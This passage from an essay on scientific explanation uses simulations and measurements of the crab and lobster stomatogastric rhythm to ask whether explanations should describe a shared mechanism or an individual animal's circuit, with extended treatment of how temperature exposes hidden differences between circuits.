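Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set the properties of this circuit. They simulated it with three model neurons, one for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for PY, joined by seven synapses. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, from no connection up to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. The number of possible circuits was therefore

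$$(5\times5\times6)\times5^4\times6^3=20{,}250{,}000.$$

Prinz and colleagues simulated every circuit. In 4,047,375 of them, or 20 per cent, the neurons fired in the right order. They then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. Each of 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, had to lie within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

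The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged over all the strengths tested. Prinz and colleagues also picked out a group of 633 circuits with even more similar rhythms, whose 15 features all lay within 10 per cent of a chosen example's. In this group, most of the synapses still varied over the whole range.

The percentages depend on which neurons and strengths the researchers put into the simulation, so they don't measure the share of all possible circuits that would work. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether searching a database of models is an adequate way to find out how variable real circuits are. Only measurements can show whether healthy animals use the different settings that produce a normal rhythm in the simulation.

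The successful circuits also shared some features. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of them. The pacemaker largely determined the period. Its fast synapse onto LP tended to be strong and its slow one weak, while its slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong, which helps LP recover before PY. Strevens would keep causes like these, and they correspond to parts of the circuit, as Kaplan and Craver require.

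How Strevens's rule against lumping applies here depends on whether the remaining differences are small variations on one mechanism or differences between several mechanisms. In a version of the circuit with 31 adjustable parameters, *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) found that gradual changes could connect two very different settings while barely affecting the rhythm, whereas changes in other directions destroyed it. This suggests that at least some of the successful circuits form one connected family. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) found a related hierarchy in a version with 20 parameters, ranging from parameter combinations that strongly affect the rhythm to ones that barely affect it, like the stiff and sloppy directions in models of cells.

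### Real animals differ too

In *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009) looked for such differences by recording the rhythm in 69 wild crabs. Its period ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but the neurons started and stopped firing at nearly the same points in the cycle in every crab.

In smaller groups, they measured what lay behind the rhythm. A current that certain hormones switch on in the LP neuron varied almost sixfold among 15 crabs. In 22 crabs, the AB neuron's synapse onto LP had an average strength of 97 nanosiemens with a standard deviation of 32, and the PD neurons' synapse averaged 57 with a standard deviation of 23. If the two varied independently, their sum would have a standard deviation of

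$$\sqrt{32^2+23^2}\approx 39.$$

The measured value was only 29, because crabs with a stronger AB synapse tended to have a weaker PD synapse. A change in one synapse partly offsets a change in the other, as with the parcel and the scale's zero error, although in the crabs the total also varies.

Measurement error can't account for most of the differences between animals, because ion-channel gene activity was much more alike between the two PD neurons in each crab than between PD neurons from different crabs. But Goaillard and colleagues warned that a correlation between two properties doesn't prove that the circuit needs it, since both might depend on the same developmental process.

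This variation is a problem for anyone who wants to describe a single mechanism. The usual approach is to measure each property in many animals and build a model from the averages. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) describes a case where this failed. Out of 2,000 model neurons, 164 fired a single spike in each burst, but a neuron built from the average properties of those 164 fired three.

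For example, suppose a neuron fires one spike whenever the product of two conductances is 1. One neuron has conductances of 4 and 0.25, and another has 0.25 and 4. Both conductances average about 2.1, and the product of these averages is about 4.5 instead of 1. So a model can have a realistic value for every part and still describe a mechanism that no animal has.

### Heat reveals the hidden differences

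Crabs experience large changes in temperature, and heat speeds up different biological processes by different amounts. Suppose the rhythm depends on the summed speeds of two processes, one that doubles in speed with every 10°C of warming and one that triples. At 11°C, one crab has speeds of 8 and 2, and another has 2 and 8, so both have a total of 10 and the same rhythm. At 31°C, the first crab's total is $8\times4+2\times9=50$ and the second's is $2\times4+8\times9=80$, so swapping the two speeds no longer leaves the rhythm unchanged.

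Real circuits behave somewhat like this. Marder reports that the crabs' rhythm gets faster as the temperature rises from 7 to 23°C but keeps its pattern in virtually every animal. At higher temperatures it breaks down, differently in each animal. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) used drugs to isolate the pacemaker and found the same variety. Above 23°C, some pacemakers sped up, some slowed down and many stopped.

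An animal's history also affects how its circuits respond to heat. In 2006 and 2016, the circuits had lost all activity by 31°C, but in 2012 and 2021, after warmer periods in the ocean, they were still working well at that temperature. At 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature, they all looked normal. These observations fit the idea that hidden differences between circuits cause the different breakdowns, but they don't show which differences do.

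*Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* (2022) provides more direct evidence from artificial circuits. The experiment connected pairs of living crab neurons through a computer, so that each neuron inhibited the other and the two took turns firing. Changing the simulated connections changed what made the neurons switch. In some circuits the active neuron stopped and released the other, while in others the silent neuron escaped the inhibition and began firing.

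Both kinds of circuit can produce a similar rhythm, but the release circuits failed easily when the researchers warmed them, while the escape circuits were more resilient. Adding a current like the one that hormones switch on in the LP neuron restored the rhythm in release circuits but had little effect in escape circuits. No one could have predicted from the normal rhythm alone which circuits the added current would restore.

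### Explaining the pattern or the animal

To explain why crabs with such different synapses nearly all have the same rhythm, we need to know what the working circuits share and why their other differences have so little effect. We couldn't learn this from a complete description of one crab, because we wouldn't know which of its properties the other crabs could do without. Batterman and Rice are right about this kind of question, and Strevens's method gives a reasonable account of which causes to include.

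Almost any simple liquid has the parabolic profile, but only 2.2 per cent of the simulated crab circuits passed the strict test. Circuits with randomly chosen settings would usually fail it, so the fact that many settings work can't explain why nearly every crab has a working circuit. Some process must bring the crabs' circuits to settings that work. Prinz and colleagues suggested that animals regulate the performance of the whole network, and *Optimization and variability can coexist* describes the feedback from a neuron's electrical activity to its number of ion channels as well established. Natural selection presumably also removes animals that can't digest their food. To explain why the rhythm is common, we therefore need to know about the mechanism crabs share for adjusting their circuits.

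If we ask instead why one crab's rhythm fails at 29°C, or how to restore it, we need to know about that crab's circuit. Kaplan and Craver's requirement makes sense here, because a treatment acts on particular parts. The same may be true in medicine. Marder notes that temperatures harmless to most people can worsen symptoms in people with multiple sclerosis or a tendency to seizures, and speculates that their neural circuits are closer to breaking down. Two patients with the same symptoms might then need different treatments.

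Frank accepts much of this, since he agrees that a model's details can help explain the variation around a pattern's main shape. In the crabs, for example, LP always fires before PY, but it starts somewhat later in the cycle in some animals than in others. Among the 22 crabs in which Goaillard and colleagues measured the PD synapse, its strength accounted for about 59 per cent of the variance in when LP starts.

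Frank also says that we must find the main cause of a pattern before we can understand the variation around it, but research on this circuit did not follow that order. Physiologists had measured the weak synapse from LP to PY by 1982, more than twenty years before the simulations showed that nearly all working circuits need it to be weak. Without those measurements, Prinz and colleagues would not have known which neurons and synapses to vary.
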